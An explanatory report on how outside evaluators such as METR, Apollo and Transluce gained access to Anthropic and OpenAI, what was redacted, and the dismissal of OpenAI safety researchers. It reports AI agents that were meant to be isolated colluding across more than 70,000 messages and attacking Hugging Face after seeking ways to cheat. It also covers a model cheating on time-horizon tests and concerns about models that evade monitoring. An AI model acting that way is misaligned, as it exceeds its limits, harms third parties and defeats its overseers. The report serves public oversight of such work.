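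## How much access did the outside evaluators get?

By early December 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had fully given outside evaluators the employee-like access that their chief executives promised in September. Anthropic came closer by letting a team from METR work much as its own risk staff do, but it removed most of the best evidence from METR's published report. OpenAI signed up four organisations for narrower studies, and one of them says its access is not employee-like.

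### What the evaluators asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and Miles Brundage's institute AVERI, answered the two promises within a week. Its open letter of 18 September set minimum conditions for embedding. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who had endorsed the "right to warn" letter two years earlier, both signed it. Besides editorial control and a ban on labs owning their evaluators, the letter asked for several other things, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026):

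- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the lab's own assessors
- unhindered contact with the board and other governing bodies
- freedom to publish results
- protection from coercion and retaliation
- several evaluators at each lab, with different specialities and points of view

Some members of the forum hoped to do this work themselves, so they had an interest in asking for generous terms. But the conditions would mainly help readers of the reports, because an evaluator who sees only what the lab selects may miss a problem, and one who fears losing access may understate it.

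OpenAI published its own plan four days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas and seven principles for outside assessment. Much of the plan depends on "safety cases", structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports a safety case, whether staff kept to its conditions, and whether training rewards models for deception. They would also try to get past OpenAI's safeguards.

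OpenAI's plan gives a lab time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, and it lets the lab ask for redactions. Both make sense for a security flaw that an attacker could exploit, but they are harder to justify for a finding that is merely embarrassing, so the limits that contracts place on them matter a lot.

### Four studies at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will be there for six weeks from early December.

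| Assessor | Question | Materials |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to subvert their developers' control, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected released and unreleased models, copies saved during training, training data, test results, monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal about problems during training? | Model internals |
| METR | Did OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) produce bad behaviour that its own tests missed? | Saved copies of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
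| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating? | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents |

Several of the evaluators' questions concern models that the public cannot use. Apollo Research will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that the models' written reasoning would reveal it. METR can set its own priorities within the training run OpenAI chose. It has also reached a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring, after a similar exercise earlier in the year.

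Goodfire's role is less like an audit. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and its findings will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign for Goodfire's independence, but the main purpose of the arrangement is to improve OpenAI's models, and informing the public is secondary.

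### How a finding reaches the public

Suppose an OpenAI engineer knows that someone switched off a monitoring system for a weekend while AI agents were still running. She wants the evaluators from Apollo Research to find out.

An OpenAI engineer can speak freely to the outside evaluators only if the company has put her on an approved list. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if she isn't on the list and approaches them anyway, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The company says that evaluators can ask to talk to people who are not on the list. That helps an evaluator who already knows whom to ask, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants to raise a concern without her managers finding out. She might also be wary because Koch reports that one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that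 autumn says the company objected to his contact with outside safety organisations.

Apollo Research cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests that the information is correct or Apollo Research establishes it independently, perhaps from the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. There is a fair reason for this rule, since a casual remark may be mistaken or out of date, but it gives OpenAI some control over what evaluators can report from their conversations with staff.

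OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. In this case, OpenAI could probably ask Apollo to remove the monitor's technical details, but would have a much weaker argument for hiding the fact that the monitor was off.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of what happens when an evaluator and a lab disagree. Transluce first takes a dispute over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI. It can then appeal to executives and to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and if that does not work, it can approach the committee directly. The committee also receives the complete, unredacted findings. This improves on the 2024 arrangement, under which the committee's members depended on OpenAI's managers and safety teams for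 most of what they knew. But the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance, so no outsider decides the dispute.

OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between an assessor and the company it assessed. Without that wait, an evaluator might go easy on a lab that could soon offer her a job, and the temptation is strong because the labs pay so well.

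### Better terms than a year earlier

These terms are restrictive, but they are much better than the ones OpenAI offered outside testers in 2025, which required OpenAI's approval for anything the testers published. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released that November show that the terms themselves were also confidential, so testers could not freely tell readers what they had agreed to.

The new assessors can describe the conditions of their access. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research calls such rights "meta-transparency" and considers them an essential part of its agreement. These rights make it harder for a lab to present a limited study as a thorough one, though they don't let an evaluator see more.

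Transluce's agreement keeps an old restriction on publishing. Its staff will examine at least one model that only OpenAI employees use, but they cannot publish results about it. This is a serious gap because the models that broke into Hugging Face in July were undergoing internal tests. If Transluce found the same tendency in an unreleased model, it would report this to the board's committee but could not tell the public.

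### Is this what Altman promised?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She said none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks talking to staff matters because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing.

Internal messages would be useful for a similar reason. They can show what worried the engineers before anyone wrote an official account. They also contain much that has nothing to do with safety, such as personal matters and legal advice, so OpenAI has some reason not to open all of Slack. It could still have offered the channels used by the teams under assessment.

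Transluce's own description of its access makes it hard to argue that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. Transluce says that working inside OpenAI will give it information outside evaluators have not generally had, but that this is not comparable to employee-like access. Transluce had good reason to present its agreement favourably, so its account is better evidence than a complaint from someone outside the programme. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI is walking back Altman's pledge, although he hopes it will use the pilots to move towards something better.

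Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, replied that the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. Anthropic had also said in September that there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

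In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies also rarely make claims about risk that are precise enough for anyone to check.

The science is unsettled, but that is a better reason for cautious conclusions than for narrow access. Evaluators who don't yet know where to look need to see more, and Altman did not make his promise conditional on someone writing a standard first. The AI Evaluator Forum had also published its conditions two months before OpenAI announced the agreements. OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

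### What Anthropic gave METR

Anthropic began with a commercial partner, Accenture. It announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test its models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. Unlike small nonprofits, Accenture has the staff to do it on a large scale. But it makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it may struggle to meet the forum's condition that an evaluator do no other significant business with the lab.

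Anthropic named METR as its embedded evaluator on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

The METR team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have company equipment and similar access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories of sensitive information that it defined in advance, and it decides whether a passage belongs in one of them.

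METR had started a large study at Anthropic before any of these announcements. From 12 August to 29 October, it examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the project.

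METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was far from certain and would not have been surprised by a speed-up of close to 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measure, a version of an index that combines many test scores, gave 1.9, which fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up.

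METR's access allowed it to compare Anthropic's public statements with what the company wrote privately, and to find a discrepancy that testing the finished model could not have revealed. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its work considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement was not false, but it would have left readers more confident that the speedup was below twofold than Anthropic's own researchers were.

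METR also disagreed with Anthropic about what the speed-up meant. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but adds that the models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold.

### Most of the best evidence stayed private

The public has to take much of what outside evaluators report on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by saying Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

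That concern is legitimate, because a report on how one lab doubled its pace could help rivals do the same, and Anthropic says it wants the industry to slow down. Anthropic also let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely and publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But outside researchers cannot check METR's reasoning without the evidence, and METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

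Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models during the assessment. Most of the assessment took place before Anthropic announced employee-like access in October, so later work may be less limited.

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR could not restrain Anthropic however much access it had. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some lab employees. Gyges points out that the rules for financial auditors would probably treat such ties as conflicts of interest. He also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

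Gyges argued in September that METR is too close to Anthropic. That charge has looked weaker since November, now that METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about a warning threshold and told readers how much evidence the company had removed. An evaluator beholden to Anthropic would have been unlikely to do either. Gyges's point about authority still stands, because the arrangement remains voluntary.

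### Google, Meta, xAI and the White House Accord

Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced embedded evaluators, but all three have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies reached on 29 September. Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia also signed, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

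The Accord calls for several layers of oversight, including internal controls, independent audits and supervision by company boards. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the text could later become the basis for federal law. For now, a company that ignores it risks embarrassment but no penalty.

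The Accord cannot explain why Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators, because they did so 17 days before it. Anthropic had also announced its partnership with Accenture before the Accord. METR's study at Anthropic began even earlier, almost four weeks before Jacob Coxon resigned. Anthropic was therefore giving outsiders substantial access before his resignation put any pressure on it, which is further evidence that he sped up a plan already under way.

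The Accord also seems to ask for less than the two companies promised. According to Anthropic's summary, the signatories pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", which a lab could probably do without letting anyone into its offices. If the Accord had been the main cause of the embedded programmes, Google, Meta or xAI might have started one too. That they haven't is only moderate evidence against the Accord being the main cause, because two months is a short time to arrange a programme.

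OpenAI's programme may be so limited partly because the company presented its agreements as meeting the Accord instead of Altman's pledge. It could then hold itself to an easier standard that the White House had approved. Anthropic cited both the Accord and its own September promise, so it remains easier to hold Anthropic to the stronger of the two.

Staff pressure explains the terms of the programmes even less well. There is no public evidence that employees shaped OpenAI's agreements, and the rules on approved contacts make it harder for employees to take their concerns to the evaluators. The evaluators probably had more influence. They asked for direct contact with the board, an unusually specific demand, and Transluce obtained a route to the board's safety committee. They also asked to publish freely, and both companies gave up the power to block a report outright but kept some power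 over the evidence in it.

| Lab | Promised | Granted by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, access | Ongoing, employee-like access for an embedded team | Six METR staff with access similar to that of its own risk teams |
| Anthropic, publication | Findings free of the company's editorial control | No veto, but redactions that removed most of METR's best evidence |
| OpenAI, access | The same as Anthropic, with details to follow | Four studies of agreed questions; restricted contact with staff; no internal Slack |
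| OpenAI, publication | Nothing specific | Reports written by the assessors, subject to redaction; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Google, Meta and xAI | Work with independent auditors or evaluators, under the Accord | No embedded programme announced |

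## How do outside evaluators help a lab's own safety team?

A lab's safety team usually knows far more about the lab's models than outside evaluators do, but it works for the managers whose launch it may want to delay. Outside evaluators can help the team by independently confirming a concern or making it public. The evidence that this helps is thin, partly because managers who back down in private rarely say so publicly. Outsiders have provided useful second opinions and published findings in documented cases, but there is no public case of them winning a safety team more time before a release, and in several cases they ran short of time themselves.

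### A second opinion

A safety researcher might believe that a new model sometimes hides its mistakes, and want three more weeks to measure how often. Her manager may have heard a similar request before every launch, and may suspect that people whose job is to look for danger will always find some. That suspicion is much harder to maintain if an outside evaluator finds the same problem with different tests. The evaluator may want more work from the lab, but has no stake in the safety team's budget or its past disputes with the product staff.

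Helen Toner describes lab staff who wanted external "guardrails that we can point to," which suggests that some would welcome outside backing. The best documented second opinions are reviews of the labs' own safety work. In October 2025 and March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk, the danger that a model might secretly undermine the people using it. METR also published its recommendations on OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, and OpenAI changed the tests in response to some of the outside reviewers' suggestions.

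However, there appears to be no public case in which management refused a safety team's request and then changed its decision because an outsider agreed with the team. OpenAI's researchers may have already wanted the gpt-oss changes, or the idea may have been new to them.

### Time to test before a release

Outside evaluators could also protect the researcher's three weeks for testing. If the lab has booked them for most of June, it can't move the launch up without telling them, and they may tell others. The internal team could run its own tests during the same weeks.

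No public case shows a scheduled outside evaluation delaying a launch. In 2025, METR had little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that it could have got better performance from the models with more effort, so the hurried tests may have understated the models' abilities. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

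The UK AI Security Institute had similar trouble in April 2026, despite its expertise and government backing. OpenAI said it had dealt with a problem in the safeguards that stop people from using GPT-5.5 for hacking, and that its own external red-teaming had confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final version.

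These cases suggest that a launch date puts outside evaluators under much the same time pressure as staff. An appointment with evaluators protects time for testing only if the lab has something to lose by breaking it, for instance because it has publicly promised them a minimum number of days with the final version.

### Findings that other people can read

When an outside evaluator publishes a finding that the safety team has already raised, it is harder for managers to ignore than an internal memo, because journalists, customers and legislators can ask what the lab did about it. For example, OpenAI publicly explained why it had rejected some of the outside recommendations on gpt-oss, which it probably wouldn't have done for suggestions from its own staff.

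Publication can also help a team defend something the lab already does well. In June 2026 METR praised OpenAI for not training its models against their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Such training can teach a model to leave its intentions out of that reasoning. A researcher who wanted OpenAI to keep avoiding it could now cite an outside evaluator.

METR's praise may have helped her, but it could not settle how easy OpenAI's models would be to monitor. Koch and colleagues point out that OpenAI's own documentation describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as harder to monitor.

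### Someone who remembers

Safety teams at OpenAI have not lasted long. The company closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness in 2024, then disbanded a successor, Mission Alignment, in February 2026 after 16 months, according to The Next Web. Its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left later that year. A new manager may not know what a predecessor promised, or why an earlier team thought a certain test was necessary.

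METR may be able to fill some of that gap. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. OpenAI answered a questionnaire for the study and gave METR updated answers a few months later. METR can therefore notice if OpenAI's account of its safeguards changes, even if everyone who wrote the first answers has left. There is no public example of METR using these records to remind a lab of a forgotten commitment.

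Memory that depends on a personal relationship is easier to lose. When OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak in the autumn, METR lost the person who had been its technical contact during the company's most serious safety incident.

### Investigating the Hugging Face break-in together

About a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, METR urged labs to log such incidents systematically and open the worst to deeper investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. By then, OpenAI was about to let METR examine the break-in.

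The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how a planned two-day stay became three visits.

| Visit | Purpose | Main records of agents' activity |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | The original investigation | About 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion |
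| 5–6 August | To learn how OpenAI had compiled the records, and run more experiments | The same transcripts |
| 15–16 August | To fill gaps that METR had pointed out | An additional, overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts |

OpenAI limited the scope to seven questions about what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July. It did not ask METR to examine the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, the quality of the company's investigation or its plans to prevent another incident. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

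OpenAI's staff did much of the work, and had to assemble the records while still investigating the incident themselves. Nine researchers answered METR's questions in some depth. One helped check that almost 19 million entries, which METR did not work with directly, contained no obvious messages between agents. Korbak dealt with METR on technical matters, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation.

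METR found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had started looking for ways to cheat after OpenAI unintentionally gave them an impossible task.

The third visit is the best public example of a lab responding quickly to an outside investigator's criticism. After METR told OpenAI in a private report that its records were incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied far more. Otherwise, METR could have published an investigation with a known gap. OpenAI may just have wanted a better answer, and METR thanked the company for its openness. But an employee asking busy colleagues for the same records would not have had a public report to strengthen the request.

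METR and OpenAI published separate reports on 26 August. METR had not seen OpenAI's report in advance, so it was not commenting on the company's version. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version of METR's report included more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 of them. METR paraphrased some of the rest and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

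The amount of material also limited the investigation. The visitors had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents in the attack had been running on. METR found mistakes in the reading agents' analysis and could not rule out that those agents had deliberately misled it.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI describes its changes since the incident. It says it now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. It is writing clearer rules about who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken.

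That last change fits METR's finding about impossible tasks, but OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion from its own data. It found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that METR and Redwood's work informed the company's analysis and that the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but it does not credit METR with any particular change. The outsiders clearly gave the public a fuller account of the incident, but there is much less evidence that they changed OpenAI's safeguards.

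### What METR could promise about GPT-5.6 Sol

A month before the break-in, METR had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on more restrictive terms. It signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. In return, METR could test the final model and a version with fewer safeguards, and read the model's raw reasoning.

METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes about half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and above 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The higher figure is well beyond what METR's tests can reliably measure, and METR considered none of its estimates robust.

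METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, so its independent judgement relied partly on the company's own evidence.

METR said it understood informally that OpenAI would check the text before publication for secrets, not for unwelcome opinions. It also said the review had changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". This warning was unusually frank, and anyone who quotes METR's findings on the model should quote it too.

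The evaluation also shows how a lab's partial disclosure can mislead a careful outsider. OpenAI had told METR about several incidents in which the model misbehaved. METR found this reassuring because a company that catches small deceptions would probably catch larger ones. It also cited OpenAI's extensive monitoring of models in internal use, but cautioned that it could not check the monitoring properly without deep access to OpenAI's internal systems. That caution proved justified in July, when agents, including some running on GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked Hugging Face during tests that OpenAI's monitors did not cover.

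### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) summarises that report and the dispute that followed. A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two of its advisory groups.

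OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but did not describe them or connect them to METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

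The researchers were more specific. The table combines Korbak, Wang and Balesni's letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, with what they said individually on social media.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Monitoring of models' reasoning; technical contact for METR | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still changing |
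| Balesni | Alignment tests; an agreement between labs to keep models' reasoning readable | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | Board members and senior executives knew of the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Wang | Co-led the work on safety cases | She opened an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes |

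Korbak says he was told the reason orally and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. All three deny leaking the details behind a September article in The Information about how hard Astra might be to monitor. They say the article undermined their own efforts to get labs to agree on limits. They also mention rumours about a shared board memo and say OpenAI never put that accusation to them.

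The letter ends with three recommendations. Korbak and colleagues want OpenAI to keep its September promise to embed outside evaluators, and they fear it could use their dismissal as a pretext to end its work with METR or narrow the evaluators' access. They also want the company to stop making its models harder to monitor as long as safety depends on monitoring. They ask OpenAI to support open discussion between its safety staff and outside organisations, with clear rules on how staff may take part.

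OpenAI's November agreements included METR, so the worst of these fears did not come true. But the company's new rules let only approved employees communicate with evaluators, so the researchers got more clarity and little of the openness they wanted.

The main dispute is whether OpenAI's rules were clear at the time. The company says they were, while the researchers say it was still developing its policies during an unprecedented investigation. Their account is plausible, because OpenAI had never handled an incident like this. But one of them could still have shared something that any reasonable reading of the rules would have forbidden. The public has seen neither the rules in force at the time nor the results of OpenAI's investigation. Employers often have legal reasons not to publish such details, so OpenAI's silence is weak evidence of guilt.

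One explanation also probably doesn't cover all three dismissals. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. That may be true of him and Korbak, whose jobs involved frequent contact with outsiders. Wang reports a reason unrelated to evaluators, although OpenAI could have used a minor breach as an excuse.

Koch and colleagues note that the news came two days after OpenAI signed the White House Accord. They accuse the company of promising to share information with evaluators and then punishing people for sharing it. That is somewhat unfair, since a company can agree to give evaluators certain records without letting every employee decide what else to hand over. But even if OpenAI was right about all three, it dismissed METR's main contact five weeks after METR's report and gave the public no detailed explanation. Other employees could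 easily conclude that working closely with outsiders puts their careers at risk.

### When outside evaluation works against the safety team

A lab can use an evaluator's name to make a release look safer than it is. Someone who learns that the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 may assume that the institute approved the version OpenAI released, when it could not properly test that version's safeguards. Managers could also use a favourable evaluation against their own staff. If a researcher wants three more weeks before a release and is told that METR found nothing alarming, she has to explain why she knows better. She may well know better, because she has had more time and access, but the outsiders will look more impartial. No public case shows a manager doing this, but the risk is a good reason for evaluators to state prominently what they could not test.

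Evaluators also depend on labs for access. In its report on the break-in, METR acknowledges that it relies on good relations with companies and worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. These considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, although METR stands by its conclusions. It also changed the report's emphasis and tone in places after comments from OpenAI. This kind of dependence is more likely to soften an evaluator's statements than to make them false, and readers would find the softening much harder to detect.

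A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blames OpenAI and not METR for this, objecting that the company imposed very restrictive terms and then took full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter calls for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and for laws to require it after serious incidents if labs won't agree. That would be an improvement, because an investigator with a legal right to return doesn't need to worry about being invited back. Until such a law exists, METR must choose between restricted access and none, and restricted access has already given the public information it would not otherwise have.

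OpenAI's dismissals raise the confidentiality objection most directly. Labs have legitimate secrets, and their staff often know the evaluators well. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, one of the organisations that now assess OpenAI. In a friendly conversation, an employee can easily say more than the contract allows, and a lab that can't trust its staff to respect those limits will probably admit fewer outsiders.

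Labs can deal with this by writing down who may share what and naming someone who can quickly answer questions when the rules are unclear. Evaluators need their own rules, and METR published its approach to protecting confidential information in February 2026. But a lab can make its rules so strict that the safety team loses most of the benefit of working with evaluators, which is the danger with OpenAI's list of approved contacts.

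## Does safety reputation or pay decide where alignment researchers work?

A strong safety reputation probably helps a lab hire alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. No public study appears to have tracked these researchers' job offers, so it is unknown how much reputation helps compared with pay. The best evidence covers AI engineers in general, for whom money and the company's prospects seem to matter a great deal.

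### Amodei's account of recruiting

Amodei writes in his November 2026 essay that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of "some responsible or positive practice X". He says rivals take an interest in X once recruits tell them about it, and he calls this a "Race to the Top", in which market-like forces lead the rest of the industry to copy good behaviour. He thinks it works best when the company setting the example is also the leading one, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

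Amodei has a stake in this claim. He concedes that a lab at the front of the field also speeds the field up, so his case for building frontier models depends partly on rivals copying Anthropic's safety practices. He never says what X was, which companies took an interest or what they changed. A company can also show interest without changing anything. A rival that hears it has lost three candidates over outside evaluation could admit evaluators, or it could just say publicly that it values them.

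He made a more specific claim earlier, in a discussion of responsible scaling at a Council on Foreign Relations event, when he said that other companies "all followed suit" within a few months of Anthropic. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The order fits his account, but the British government had asked the leading labs to set out their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, which gave all of them the same reason to write one.

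In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) calls the company's strategy "deeply flawed" but accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. This doesn't show whether recruits influenced those improvements.

### What people give up for work they prefer

When workers accept lower pay for a job they like better, economists call the pay they give up a compensating differential. It is hard to measure because employers that offer attractive work often hire more capable people and pay them more. Someone comparing average salaries at two labs might find that the lab with the better safety record pays more, and wrongly conclude that nobody gives up money for safety.

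In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared job offers made to the same person, using a sample of biologists finishing postdoctoral posts. He looked at whether each company let its researchers take part in open science, for instance by publishing. Companies that allowed publication offered the same scientist roughly 20–25% less than companies that did not.

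Stern distinguished two opposing effects of open science on pay. Scientists who enjoy it will accept less money to do it, but a company that takes part may learn of valuable discoveries earlier and share the resulting profits with its staff. Outside evaluation could also affect pay both ways. A researcher might accept lower pay to work where somebody independent checks the models, while a lab whose evaluators caught expensive mistakes could afford to pay her more.

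Other economists have tested whether an employer's good deeds attract applicants. In *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List set up a data-entry firm and randomly varied what they told job seekers about its pay and its work for good causes. Mentioning the good causes increased applications by about 25%, roughly as much as raising the wage by 36%. In Vanessa Burbano's 2016 experiments, online freelancers asked for less pay after reading about an employer's social responsibility, and the best performers gave up the most pay.

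These percentages can't reliably be applied to alignment researchers. The data-entry workers were choosing short jobs at modest hourly wages. Someone who earns a million dollars a year can more easily afford to give up a quarter of it, but that is also far more money. Stern's biologists are a closer match, though the freedom to publish helps a scientist's own career, and outside evaluation of her employer may not.

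The experiments also suggest a problem with relying on recruits to improve scrutiny. Applicants responded to a description of the employer that they could hardly check. If AI researchers behave similarly, a lab could gain most of the recruiting benefit by announcing that it admits evaluators, even if it gave them poor access. To prevent this, candidates would have to ask about details, such as whether the evaluators can read internal messages or publish results on unreleased models.

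### Where AI engineers go

Anthropic has competed well for technical staff since at least 2025. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers, put the company's retention at 80% in its May report on technology hiring, which Fortune (2025) explains as the share of people hired in the previous two years who had stayed. Engineers were also eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and the ratio between Google DeepMind and Anthropic was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

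The most recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that in August 2026 analysed 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports how many people each lab hired for every one who left. The table shows these ratios beside the SignalFire retention rates.

| Lab | Recent hires retained, 2025 | Hires for each departure |
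|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026), down from about 12 (second quarter of 2023) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

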